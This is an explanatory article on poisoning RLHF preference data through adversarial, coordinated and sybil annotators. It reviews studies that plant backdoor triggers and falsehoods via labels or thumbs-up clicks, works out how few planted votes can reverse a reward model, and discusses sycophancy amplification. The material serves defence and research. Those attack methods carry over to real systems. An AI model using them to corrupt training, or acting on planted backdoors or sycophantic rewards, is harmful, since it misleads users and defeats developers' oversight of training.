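# Adversarial and sybil annotators in learning from human feedback, and anchors for robust reward models

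## Learning a reward from human judgments, and what an anchor is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. The model first goes through pretraining, where it learns to predict text from a very large body of human writing. This gives it broad knowledge, but at this stage it tends to reproduce whatever that writing contained, including harmful material. Developers then ask people, called annotators, which answers they prefer, and train the model to produce more answers like those. Some annotators are contractors, and others are ordinary users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

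Learning a reward from human judgments relies on annotators reporting what they think, but some deliberately don't. An adversarial annotator gives judgments meant to change the trained model. A sybil is one of several accounts that one party controls but that appear to belong to different people. Researchers have proposed three remedies: check who the annotators are, combine their judgments so that a few false ones cannot distort the result, or constrain the learned reward with an anchor, which is a source of judgment that the annotators do not control.

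### From a label to a trained model

The standard example is still the pipeline OpenAI used to build InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and took most of the prompts (the questions or instructions given to a model) from its customers. The contractors first wrote example answers, which the model learned to imitate. The model then produced four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a contractor ranked the answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 preference pairs, each made of two answers to one prompt and a label for the preferred one. When several annotators judge the same answers, the developer also has to combine their judgments, for instance by majority rule. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) lists this as a separate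 step.

The developer uses the pairs to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. The language model being trained, called the policy, then answers new prompts and learns to write answers that score highly. Humans don't label these answers, so the annotators never see most of the answers that their labels influence.

The reward model rests on an assumption about how people choose, the Bradley–Terry model. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two answers, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

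$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r(A) - r(B)) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The gap is 1, and the formula predicts that about 73 annotators in 100 will choose A. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same prediction, since only the gap counts.

Training runs this backwards, from labels to scores. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set it out, the developer looks for the reward function that makes the observed labels most probable, which means minimising the loss

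$$L(r) = -\mathbb{E}\,[\log \sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))]$$

over all pairs, where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the other. Each label pulls on the gap with a force equal to one minus the probability that the model gave it. At a gap of 1, a label for A pulls with force 0.27 and a label for B pulls the other way with force 0.73. A surprising label therefore pulls nearly three times as hard as an expected one, whether it comes from a thoughtful dissenter or a liar. The pulls balance when 73 labels in 100 favour A.

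Developers rarely collect a hundred votes on one pair. In practice, a reward model is a neural network that generalizes from each labeled pair to similar prompts, so a false label also changes the scores of answers that nobody has judged.

In the last stage the policy $\pi$ maximises expected reward minus a penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x, y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, usually the model before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from the reference policy's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that drift is penalized. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy among the kinds of answers on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

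The penalty also makes it harder for an attacker to promote bad answers, but it protects less against plausible falsehoods than against outlandish answers. At the optimum, the policy's odds between two answers are the reference policy's odds multiplied by $e^{\mathrm{gap}/\beta}$, where the gap is the difference in their rewards. With $\beta$ at 0.5, a false gap of 1 in favour of the worse answer multiplies its odds by about seven. If the reference policy produced the two equally often, the trained policy will produce the worse one about seven times as often as the better one. If the reference policy favoured the better answer by a million to one, the attacker would need a false gap of almost 7 to make the two equally likely.

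Two common variants need no separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the Bradley–Terry loss to the same preference pairs but writes the reward in terms of the policy. Thumbs-up training, such as *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), also needs no pairs and learns from single answers marked good or bad.

### Kinds of bad annotator

Labels go wrong for different reasons, and the reason matters because some errors cancel out over many annotators while others add up.

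Careless annotators are the mildest case. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that annotators are often paid a fixed sum per example, which encourages them to rush. If 20 of the hundred voters above tossed a coin instead of reading, the learned gap would shrink from 1 to about 0.77, and A would still win. However, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer without holding any preference, and they found that the resulting inconsistency, unlike coin tosses, skews answers in particular directions. Filtering out the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

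A biased but honest annotator reports a real opinion that differs systematically from the one the developer wants to learn. One person may read "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Each may be consistent, so asking the same question twice will not expose the difference. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the further possibility that working conditions shift many raters' labels in the same direction, a bias that averaging would not remove. No attack was involved when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because it flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) partly blames a new reward signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

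Self-interested annotators misreport their preferences to pull the model towards their own taste. Someone who mildly prefers short answers might mark every long one as worse, whatever its merits, because they expect other annotators to favour long ones. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, study this behaviour in systems that simply average feedback. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, model the annotator as labelling according to a made-up reward function instead of their true one. In principle, a developer can remove the motive with a strategyproof rule, under which no single annotator gains by misreporting. Such a rule doesn't stop someone who truly wants a harmful model, because their honest labels already push the model towards harm.

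A malicious annotator may act alone, and real cases of cheating and sabotage exist. Casper and colleagues describe one who plants a hidden trigger by preferring harmful answers whenever a certain phrase appears in the prompt. *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention* (2013) separates a worker's intention from the worker's skill, because an adversary who cannot tell which answer is right can only guess. On two-way questions, an adversary who lies every time is useful, because the developer can give the answers a negative weight. A capable attacker therefore has reason to answer honestly most of the time and lie only where it matters to the attack. In the hundred-vote example, if 20 of the voters always chose B, the gap would shrink to about 0.34, and it would take 32 to reverse the order. On a pair that honest people split 55 to 45, ten would be enough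 to reverse it.

Coordinated annotators share a target and falsify their labels in the same direction. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) treats collusion as a particularly hard case for crowdsourcing. The usual defence is to filter out adversaries as outliers, but the members of a large enough group no longer look like outliers.

Sybils give a single attacker the same power without the need to recruit anyone. The term comes from computer networking. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed that a system relying on many independent participants loses that protection once one party can present many identities. It also showed that, without a central authority to certify identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022) describes an attacker in paid crowdsourcing who submits the same random answers from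 many accounts. The honest workers on the task then appear to be the ones who disagree, so a check on agreement penalizes them and favors the attacker.

### What the attacker controls

Attack studies differ a good deal in how much access they grant, and their success rates are hard to compare without knowing it.

The weakest attacker controls only the label. The developer supplies the prompt and both answers, and the attacker picks the wrong one. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) calls this "arguably the most realistic scenario". Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, note that an attacker could sign up as an annotator, open fake accounts, infect real users' devices with malware, or bribe existing annotators. They limit how many labels the attacker can flip. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in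 *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, model a corrupted label as a Bradley–Terry choice with an extra term added to the reward gap. The term is zero for most pairs. A term of −4 on a true gap of 1 cuts the chance of a correct label from 73% to about 5%.

A single contractor's share of the labels can be large. If forty contractors divide the work equally, each labels 2.5% of the data. The division is often unequal. *WebGPT* (2021), which describes a question-answering model that used a web browser, reports that five of about 56 contractors provided around half of the data. By comparison, Wu and colleagues needed to flip only 0.3% of labels in their most extreme case.

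Ordinary users often control the prompt as well. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) devised an attack in which the user never writes the answer that enters the training data. The user asks the model to toss a coin and state a truth on heads and a chosen falsehood on tails, then clicks thumbs-up whenever the model states the falsehood. Contractors can also control the prompt. Casper and colleagues point to one project that let contractors hold open-ended conversations with the model on any subject.

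The strongest attacker writes the answers as well as judging them. According to Hillel and colleagues, earlier work on poisoning preference data typically assumed that the attacker controls both the query and the response. That assumption fits someone who contributes finished preference pairs to a dataset, but it overstates what a person with a thumbs-up button can do. InstructGPT's contractors had some of this control at the first stage, where they wrote the example answers.

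### What an anchor adds

Whatever the access, the developer has no correct value to check a preference against. Wu and colleagues observe that even manual screening therefore cannot reliably tell a planted label from an unusual opinion. Everything the reward model learns about what people want comes from the same annotators whose honesty is in doubt.

An anchor is a source of judgment outside the annotators' control that limits how far their labels can move the learned reward. Both halves of the definition matter. Agreement among annotators fails the first, since the annotators produce it. A set of expert judgments that the developer consults only after training fails the second. In symbols, the developer minimises

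$$L(r) + \lambda\, D(r, r_{\mathrm{anchor}})$$

where $D$ measures disagreement with the anchor and $\lambda$ sets its weight. At $\lambda = 0$ the annotators decide everything, and as $\lambda$ grows they decide less and less.

In the voting example, an anchor acts like a block of extra votes. Honest people split 73 to 27 for A. An attacker then opens 50 accounts that all choose B, which puts B ahead 77 to 73. If we add an anchor worth 50 votes, split in the same proportion as the honest votes, A leads 109.5 to 90.5, though the gap is reduced to 0.19. The anchor would have the same effect on the votes of 50 real newcomers who sincerely preferred B.

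There are three candidate kinds of anchor. The first is a trusted set, a small collection of human judgments checked carefully enough to treat as honest. Developers already use something similar to grade annotators. In *WebGPT*, researchers completed about 100 comparisons themselves and gave the same ones to every contractor. The researchers agreed with the contractors 74% of the time, about as often as contractors agreed with one another, so a single disagreement with the trusted set is weak evidence of bad faith.

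Independent reward models are a second candidate. A developer trains several on other data, or has AI judges compare the answers, and uses their votes to decide whether a label is reliable.

The third is the pretrained prior, the tendencies a model has before it sees any preference data. Coyne notes that when a language model judges answers against written principles, its interpretation of them comes from pretraining. The KL penalty already ties the policy to an earlier model in a crude way, but that model is usually not the pretrained one. In InstructGPT, it had already learned from the contractors' example answers, so the contractors had partly shaped it.

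Whether any of these is worth its cost depends on four questions.

1. How few attackers suffice? If an attack needs a third of all annotators, checking identities may be enough. If it needs a handful of accounts, even a good check will sometimes let enough of them through.

2. Do anchors fail independently of the annotators and of each other? Three reward models that share a blind spot give roughly the protection of one.

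3. Can an attacker move the anchor? A developer who retrains every few months and takes the latest model as the new reference policy may be anchoring to last season's poison.

4. Whose values does the anchor carry? Coyne distinguishes annotators who merely extend the designers' own judgment from annotators who have some authority of their own, as representatives of the public. Designers who overrule the first kind lose nothing by it. If annotators are there as representatives, an anchor strong enough to stop a sybil attack can also overrule the people the model is supposed to answer to.

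## How much a few coordinated annotators can change

Attackers only have to outvote the honest annotators on a topic to change how a reward model scores responses about it. Most topics make up very little of a preference dataset, so a small number of votes can be enough.

### 121 votes in 100,000

Suppose a developer has 100,000 preference pairs, and 200 of them are about whether a certain herb cures migraine. In each of these, answer A denies the cure and answer B affirms it. Honest annotators choose A in 160 pairs and B in 40, so the reward model learns a gap of ln(160/40), about 1.39, in favour of A. A coordinated group then adds 121 votes for B. B now leads by 161 to 160, which reverses the learned preference, although the new votes make up only about 0.12% of the data.

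More generally, if a topic has $m$ honest labels and a fraction $p$ of them favour the better answer, the attackers need more than

$$(2p - 1)\,m$$

votes of their own. The size of the whole dataset does not appear in the formula. A topic with ten honest labels, split eight to two, falls to seven votes. A topic with 100,000 honest labels, split in the same proportion, takes more than 60,000.

A lead of one vote leaves the two answers almost level. The attackers need 280 votes to make the reward model favour B by two to one, and 600 to reverse the original four-to-one preference, which is still only 0.6% of the data. Attackers who can change existing labels need far fewer, because each flip takes a vote from A and gives it to B, so 61 flips are enough to put B ahead.

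These numbers assume that the attackers choose where to vote, which contractors often can't do. If the developer assigns pairs at random, a dishonest contractor sees the migraine pairs only as often as everyone else does. To reverse the result, the attackers then have to make up more than 37.5% of the workforce, or 16 out of 40 equally busy contractors. Users of a chatbot choose their own prompts, so 121 accounts that each vote once could reverse the result even if there are millions of other users.

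Random errors do much less damage than coordinated votes. If 121 careless votes were spread evenly across the dataset, the migraine topic would receive about a quarter of a vote on average. Even if all 121 landed there, they would split about equally, and A would still lead by roughly 220 to 100, with a gap of 0.79. Swapping 10% of the original labels at random would leave A ahead by about 148 to 52. On average, A keeps its lead until half the labels are wrong. Random errors can reverse the majority on topics with very few labels, but an attacker can't control these reversals. With five labels split four to one, random swaps of 10% reverse the majority about one time in twenty.

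The example simplifies by treating the topic as independent of the rest of the data. If a reward model has learned from thousands of other medical questions to give unsupported cures low scores, the planted votes might have less effect. The model might also apply the false preference to other herbs. Counting votes can't show which effect is larger, so the experiments below matter more than the arithmetic.

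### From a small tilt to a changed model

Policy training can turn a narrow lead in the reward model into a large change in behaviour. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this happens for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong, but the mathematics applies to any behaviour that the reward favours. A reward gap between two answers multiplies their odds by $e^{\mathrm{gap}/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is again the weight of the KL penalty. If the two answers are equally likely under the reference policy, their odds after training therefore equal the ratio of votes raised to the power $1/\beta$.

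Suppose the attackers in the migraine example cast 130 votes, so that B leads 170 to 160, with 51.5% of the vote. The trained policy then gives answer B 65% of the time with $\beta$ at 0.1, and 95% of the time with $\beta$ at 0.02. Without the attackers, the honest four-to-one majority would have produced a policy that, with $\beta$ at 0.1, gave A about a million times for every B.

The same paper has an exact expression for the change in how often a behaviour occurs:

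$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

Here $p$ is the reference policy's probability of the behaviour, $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over answers that show it, $m_0$ is the same average over answers that don't, and $Z$ is the average over all answers. The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest at $p = 1/2$ and close to zero when $p$ is near 0 or 1, so attackers get the most from questions where the reference policy shows the behaviour about half the time.

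Because the averages are of exponentials, a few very high scores can outweigh everything else. Suppose every honest answer scores 1, while 99 in 100 false answers score 0 and the other scores 5. With $\beta$ at 5, training makes false answers rarer. With $\beta$ at 0.5, it makes them much more common, because it shifts the policy toward the rare false answer that scores 5. An evaluation of average scores would miss this increase, because honest answers still score much higher on average.

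Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction on factual questions in which the user hints at a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy increased on the questions where the reward favoured agreement and decreased on the others. The experiment involved no attacker, so it is evidence only about amplification, but it suggests that a planted bias would grow in the same way.

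### What attackers need in theory

In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) ask how many preference pairs attackers must add to make the trained policy match their chosen target. They assume a simplified reward model that computes a weighted sum of fixed features of an answer. They also assume very capable attackers, who know the clean data and can write pairs of answers that differ in any way they like.

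Their result for RLHF rests on a limit to what one planted pair can do. If the attackers' target reward separates the planted answers by a margin $x$, the pair's pull towards that target is $x/(1+e^{x})$. This rises at first and then falls, because a model that has nearly reached the target already expects a very lopsided pair to go the attackers' way. The maximum is about 0.278. In the simplest case, with no KL penalty, it is enough to add

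$$n = \left\lceil \frac{R}{0.278} \right\rceil$$

pairs, where $R$ measures how strongly the clean training data pull the reward away from the target. If the clean data already favour the target, $R$ is zero and the attackers have nothing to do.

From this, Nika and colleagues derive an upper bound on the number of pairs an attacker needs, which grows in proportion to the size of the clean dataset. The bound gives a number that is enough even if all the clean data strongly counteract the attack, so it doesn't prove that adding honest data always raises the number needed. In the migraine example, 99,800 of the 100,000 pairs have no direct bearing on the attack.

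For DPO, they also prove a minimum:

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda}{0.278}\left(\lVert \theta^{\dagger} - \theta_{\mathrm{ref}} \rVert - \sqrt{\epsilon'}\right)^{2} - \bar n$$

The distance is between the parameters of the target and reference policies, $\lambda$ is the strength of a term that keeps the parameters near the reference, $\epsilon'$ is the error the attackers will accept, and $\bar n$ is the number of clean pairs. The further the target is from the reference policy, the more pairs the attackers need, and the harder DPO is to attack relative to RLHF. But the lower bound falls as clean data are added, because it allows for every clean pair helping the attackers. With a large clean dataset, it drops below zero and becomes uninformative.

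Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, describe this earlier work as showing that attackers need an amount of poison that scales with the original dataset. The theorems support the weaker claim that such an amount suffices. Their own paper covers attackers who can only flip existing labels, again for DPO with a simplified policy. In that setting each flip shifts the gradient, the direction in which training moves the parameters, by a fixed amount of at most $2\beta$. If $g$ is the gradient of the clean loss at the attackers' target, the number of flips must be at least

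$$\frac{\lVert g \rVert - \varepsilon}{2\beta}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated error. Unlike the ceiling for RLHF, this is a true minimum. Reaching it doesn't guarantee success, because flips have to come from pairs that already exist and the right combination may not be among them. Deciding whether it is there is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case. An attacker who wants to promote the herb can flip nothing if nobody has asked about migraine.

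### Early attacks on preference data

Researchers began testing such attacks on language models in 2023. RankPoison (2023) changed preference labels but not the answers, while Best-of-Venom (2024) inserted new pairs.

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) let the attacker choose the prompt and the label but not the answers. The attacker's aim was to plant a backdoor that would make the model comply with any harmful request, but only when the prompt contained a secret trigger. Poisoning 0.5% of the data, about 212 conversations, cut the reward model's accuracy on prompts with the trigger from 75% to 44%. Accuracy on ordinary prompts held up even when 10% of the data was poisoned.

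Getting the backdoor into the policy was much harder and required poisoning about 5% of the data, or some 2,100 conversations, for models of up to 13 billion parameters. The attacker doesn't control the answers the policy writes during training, since the reward model scores them. Less poisoned data was enough when the attacker targeted a single harmful subject, which fits the voting example, or when the models trained for longer.

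*POISONBENCH* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 open models, mostly trained with DPO. The attacker could rewrite the answers as well. In one test, the attacker used 3% of the pairs to train the model to mention a chosen brand or political subject after a trigger. The average increase in such mentions ranged from less than one percentage point to about 82, depending on the model. Larger models were not reliably more resistant. The increase fell from 67 points in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to 12 in the 13-billion one, but rose from 31 points in the 7-billion Qwen 2.5 model to 78 in the 14-billion one.

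### Attacks through the thumbs-up button

Hillel and colleagues tested their coin-toss attack mainly on Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, which they trained with KTO. The basic training set held 2,000 examples, including 200 from the attacker that promoted claims about things that don't exist, such as an invented animal. A public preference dataset stood in for the honest users.

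Before the attack, the model chose a false statement over a true one 5% of the time. Afterwards, it did so 65% of the time under the stronger version of the attack and 51% under the weaker. An attacker who could write the training answers directly reached 97%, so a user's limited access does make the attack less effective. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who relied on such tests would have seen nothing wrong.

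They also planted false financial news. The small model often guesses wrongly about ambiguous financial questions, so it chose the false headline 34% of the time even before poisoning. With 200 poisoned examples out of 2,000, that rose to 81%. With 100 poisoned examples mixed into 10,000 clean ones, it was still 73%.

The attack had much less effect on open questions, which are closer to how people usually use a chatbot than a choice between two statements. When asked to describe the invented animal or report the news, the model gave answers that mostly reflected its earlier training. This held for training sets of up to 5,000 examples, with up to 40% of them poisoned. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, false answers reached 16%. Hillel and colleagues expect that enough poisoned data would close the gap between open questions and two-statement choices, but 16%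 with half the data poisoned is weak evidence for that.

Insecure code was the exception. After training on 200 poisoned examples out of 2,000, the model wrote code with a known security flaw in 60% of open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that training strengthens an existing behavior more easily than it overturns existing knowledge. The factor $p(1-p)$ is consistent with this explanation. The pretraining data contained both secure and insecure code, and the model could already produce either, but it had no tendency to describe an animal that nobody had written about.

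The attack was also weaker under DPO. With the same 2,000 examples, the false statement gained 11% on the multiple-choice questions, relative to the model before training, and appeared in 5% of open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to KTO and conclude that the vulnerability doesn't depend on the training method. It is fair to say that the attack works under both methods, but the figure of 65% makes it hard to agree that it works comparably well.

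### Attacks by people who supply finished data

Even attackers who write the answers themselves have had mixed success. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) study suppliers whose data raises a model's benchmark score, so that developers want to use it, but also plants a backdoor. When the developer trained the model to imitate the poisoned answers, the backdoor worked in 82 to 100% of tests.

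The attack did much worse with preference data. Wu and colleagues poisoned 10% of the pairs to make the model express a negative view of AI whenever the subject came up, then trained with DPO. The rate of such answers rose from 1% to 30% in Pythia-2.8B, and from 1% to 7% in Qwen2.5-7B. They ran each configuration once, so the difference between the two models could be partly due to chance.

Both models had learned the planted preference. After training, they gave the attacker's answer a higher probability than its rival on about 99% of the poisoned pairs, up from under 7%, but they didn't often write such answers in response to new prompts. DPO trains a model to rank one answer above another, and the model can do that by making the rejected answer less likely while the preferred one stays rare. Measuring only the reward would have made this attack look almost perfect.

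In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested attackers who contribute to more than one stage of training, as InstructGPT's contractors did. The attackers again tried to plant a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests. Poisoning the example answers worked at first, but later training on clean preferences brought the attack's success rate back to near zero.

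That apparent cure was misleading. With Qwen3 1.7B under DPO, poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs alone gave a success rate of 92.8%. Poisoning 0.5% at the first stage and 1% at the second gave 100%, and reached it faster. The 0.5% applies only to 4,500 examples of refusing harmful requests, so it means about 23 examples. The split attack probably used fewer poisoned examples in total than the attack on preference pairs alone.

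The interaction was stronger with a separate reward model. Poisoning either the example answers or 5% of the reward model's data achieved almost nothing alone, but doing both succeeded in all but the smallest of the models tested. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that developers who test each stage separately will underestimate the danger. The benefit of combining the attacks depended on a shared plan. When two attackers used different triggers without knowing of each other, the one at the later stage dominated.

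This pattern doesn't quite fit the theory, in which DPO becomes harder to attack than training through a reward model as the attackers' goal moves away from the reference policy. In these experiments, poisoning 2% of pairs was enough to compromise DPO, while training through a reward model withstood 5%. The theory assumes that training finds the exact optimum, but in practice, as Rando and Tramèr found, much of the poisoning's effect on the reward model doesn't carry over to the policy.

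| Study | What the attacker controlled | Poisoned data | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Prompts and labels | 0.5% | Reward model accuracy on triggered prompts fell from 75% to 44% |
| Rando and Tramèr | Prompts and labels | About 5% | Backdoor survived policy training |
| Fu and colleagues | Prompts, answers and labels | 3% | Mentions of a chosen subject rose by under 1 to 82 points |
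| Hillel and colleagues | Prompts and ratings | 200 of 2,000 examples | Choice of a false claim rose from 5% to 65% |
| Hillel and colleagues | Prompts and ratings | 100, plus 10,000 clean | Choice of false news rose from 34% to 73% |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Example answers, then prompts and labels | About 23 examples, then 1% of pairs | Backdoor worked in 100% of tests |
| Wu and colleagues, BenchDoor with DPO | Prompts, answers and labels | 10% | Target behaviour rose from 1% to 30% in one model and to 7% in another |

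The effects in the last column are measured on different scales. Choosing a false statement from a list of two is much easier than producing it unprompted. The triggers also differ. A fixed phrase gives the model a simple cue to learn, while a broad subject such as AI appears in many forms. This may be one reason why 1.5% of pairs had a larger effect in Sanderson and colleagues' study than 10% did in BenchDoor.

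### Damage that accuracy hides

Developers usually check a reward model by its accuracy, the percentage of held-out pairs on which it scores the preferred answer higher. Accuracy is a poor way to detect both random and coordinated errors, for different reasons.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, randomly swapped labels in Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset, which records people's judgments of how helpful or harmless an answer is, and trained two reward models on the result. Halving the average reward gap took swapping 16.3% of the labels for DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and 32.6% for Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion). These figures are similar to the one in the voting example, where swapping about 22% of the labels halves the gap on a topic that splits honest people 80 to 20.

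Accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, and DeBERTa's accuracy was still above 61% with 30% swapped. This is because accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher. A pair whose score gap shrinks from 1.4 to 0.7 still counts as correct, even though the reward model now gives the policy a much weaker push towards the better answer.

Wu also used the damaged reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers from a language model, and judged the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. The benefit of picking the top-scoring answer shrank as Wu swapped more labels. With 50% of the labels swapped, it was no better than picking at random. The damaged models' scores still rose as the number of candidates grew, so a developer watching those scores would have seen steady improvement.

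The location of errors matters as much as their number. When Wu concentrated 30% label swaps in a chosen part of the data instead of scattering them, the harm ranged from modest to an almost complete loss of the signal, depending on the part. Robust training losses that correct for evenly scattered errors are therefore poorly suited to patterned ones.

A coordinated attack on a small topic is even harder to detect. In the migraine example, a reward model that learns the reversed preference drops from 80% to 20% accuracy on the topic, but its overall accuracy falls by only 0.12 percentage points because the topic supplies one pair in 500. This assumes that the held-out labels are honest, and the drop is smaller if the test set also includes the attackers' votes.

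### Share or number

In tests with false news, Hillel and colleagues found that an attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and that adding clean ones made little difference. They cite Souly and colleagues (2025), who reached a similar conclusion about poisoned training text. Most attack studies report poison as a percentage of the data, which suggests that a developer can dilute an attack by collecting more honest labels, but Hillel and colleagues dispute this. If they are right, a larger dataset offers no protection by itself, because attackers who need a few hundred examples today would still need only a few hundred if the dataset were ten times the size.

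The older results don't show whether an attack's effect depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the dataset. Fu and colleagues found a log-linear relationship between the effect and the percentage of poisoned data, and Rando and Tramèr also varied the percentage. But when researchers add poison to a dataset of fixed size, the number and the share rise together, so either could be the cause. Hillel and colleagues' test is more informative because they varied the clean and poisoned data separately.

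However, the clean data that Hillel and colleagues added came from a general-purpose dataset with little to do with the fake headlines. They suggest that such feedback fails to cancel the poisoned feedback because it pushes the model in unrelated directions. They did not add honest votes on the same headlines, which might well have helped.

The voting example reconciles the two positions. If the developer grows the dataset from 100,000 pairs to a million and every topic grows in proportion, migraine has 2,000 honest labels and the attackers need 1,201 votes, about ten times as many as before but still 0.12% of the dataset. If the extra pairs are all about other subjects, 121 votes are still enough, and their share falls to about 0.012%. The attack's success therefore depends on the number of planted labels relative to the honest labels about the same question. Similarly, $R$ in the RLHF theorem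 depends on how strongly the clean data count against the target, not simply on how many there are.

This also explains why an attacker can plant a backdoor with relatively few examples. Honest annotators never use the secret trigger, so there are no honest votes on it to outnumber. Their labels still resist the backdoor indirectly, because the model has to learn an exception to a rule that the rest of the data support. That may be why Rando and Tramèr needed a couple of hundred examples rather than a handful. Extra honest labels help a developer most on subjects that an attacker might plausibly target. Collecting them is practical for elections or vaccines, less practical for an obscure company's share price, and close to impossible for a trigger that only the attacker knows.

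### Evidence from small open models

The largest model in any of these experiments had 32 billion parameters, and most had 8 billion or fewer. Commercial developers don't let outsiders poison their training runs, so researchers have tested models they can train themselves. Nobody knows whether commercial models are more or less vulnerable than these. Rando and Tramèr saw no clear effect of model size, Fu and colleagues saw effects in both directions, and in Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, the attack on the reward model worked only on the larger models.

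The most direct evidence about a stronger system comes from Hillel and colleagues, who tested one step of their attack on GPT-5. Given their coin-toss prompts, GPT-5 produced the planted falsehood 43% of the time, so a more capable model will still supply answers for an attacker to reward. They had no means of testing whether a few hundred such rewards would change the model.

Commercial training also differs from these experiments in ways that probably make it harder to attack. Developers may filter feedback or limit how much any account contributes, and they combine user ratings with other reward signals. For mathematics and programming, they can often replace the learned reward with an automatic check, and Sanderson and colleagues point out that such training has no preference labels to poison. The risk remains for subjects that people have to judge, such as tone, advice and contested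 facts. User ratings can change how a commercial model behaves, and OpenAI partly blamed them for the flattering GPT-4o update, but that change took a very large number of people rating as they normally do.

In all of these experiments, the researchers edited or simulated a dataset. None of them opened accounts, bribed contractors or tried to get past a platform's checks. The results therefore give a rough idea of how many planted labels can change a small model, but very little evidence of how many people or fake accounts it would take to get that many labels accepted.

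## The case for checking who annotates

To poison preference data, an attacker has to get false labels accepted, and each label comes from an account. One person can easily create many accounts when a website asks only for an email address. If the developer ensures that every account belongs to a different real person, the attacker has to recruit people instead. Recruiting people costs more than creating accounts, and the people approached may refuse or report the attempt.

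In the migraine example with randomly assigned pairs, the attackers needed 16 of the 40 contractor accounts. Two people with eight accounts each could carry out the attack. If the developer limits each person to one account, the attack requires 16 people willing to lie, any of whom could reveal it.

A developer that hires its annotators can also assign the pairs, so that nobody can choose the migraine questions. It can track how long each person takes, mix in hidden test questions with known answers, and stop paying people who fail them. On this view, a developer that verifies, pays and monitors its annotators has removed most of the threat.

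### Why someone has to vouch

Douceur's argument is about computers that cooperate over a network, but much of it also applies to annotators. A computer's only evidence about an unfamiliar computer is the messages it receives. Without an outside authority, two unfamiliar computers can prove that they are distinct only by doing something that one alone could not, such as solving two hard puzzles at once.

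Such tests have two weaknesses. They have to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so an attacker with 50 times that participant's resources can pass as 50 participants. And unless everyone takes the test at the same time, the attacker can reuse the same resources to create any number of identities, one after another. If an annotation platform admitted anyone who passed a one-hour exam, one person could open the 121 accounts needed in the migraine example in about three 40-hour weeks.

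Letting existing members vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem. If two members must vouch for each newcomer, two attackers who are already inside can admit as many fake members as they like. Even a lone attacker with minimal resources can create fake members if existing members test newcomers at different times. The attacker passes one group's test under one name, then the next group's under another. With 1,000 honest members, ten of whom must vouch for each newcomer, the attacker can gain 100 identities this way.

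Without an authority, the system is safe only if all participants have nearly equal resources, they test all newcomers simultaneously, and a newcomer needs more vouchers than there are attackers in the whole system. Douceur argues that no large network can meet these conditions, and a platform with freelancers on several continents can't either. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* later sorted 90 papers on the subject and found that about half either recommended a trusted authority or offered no solution.

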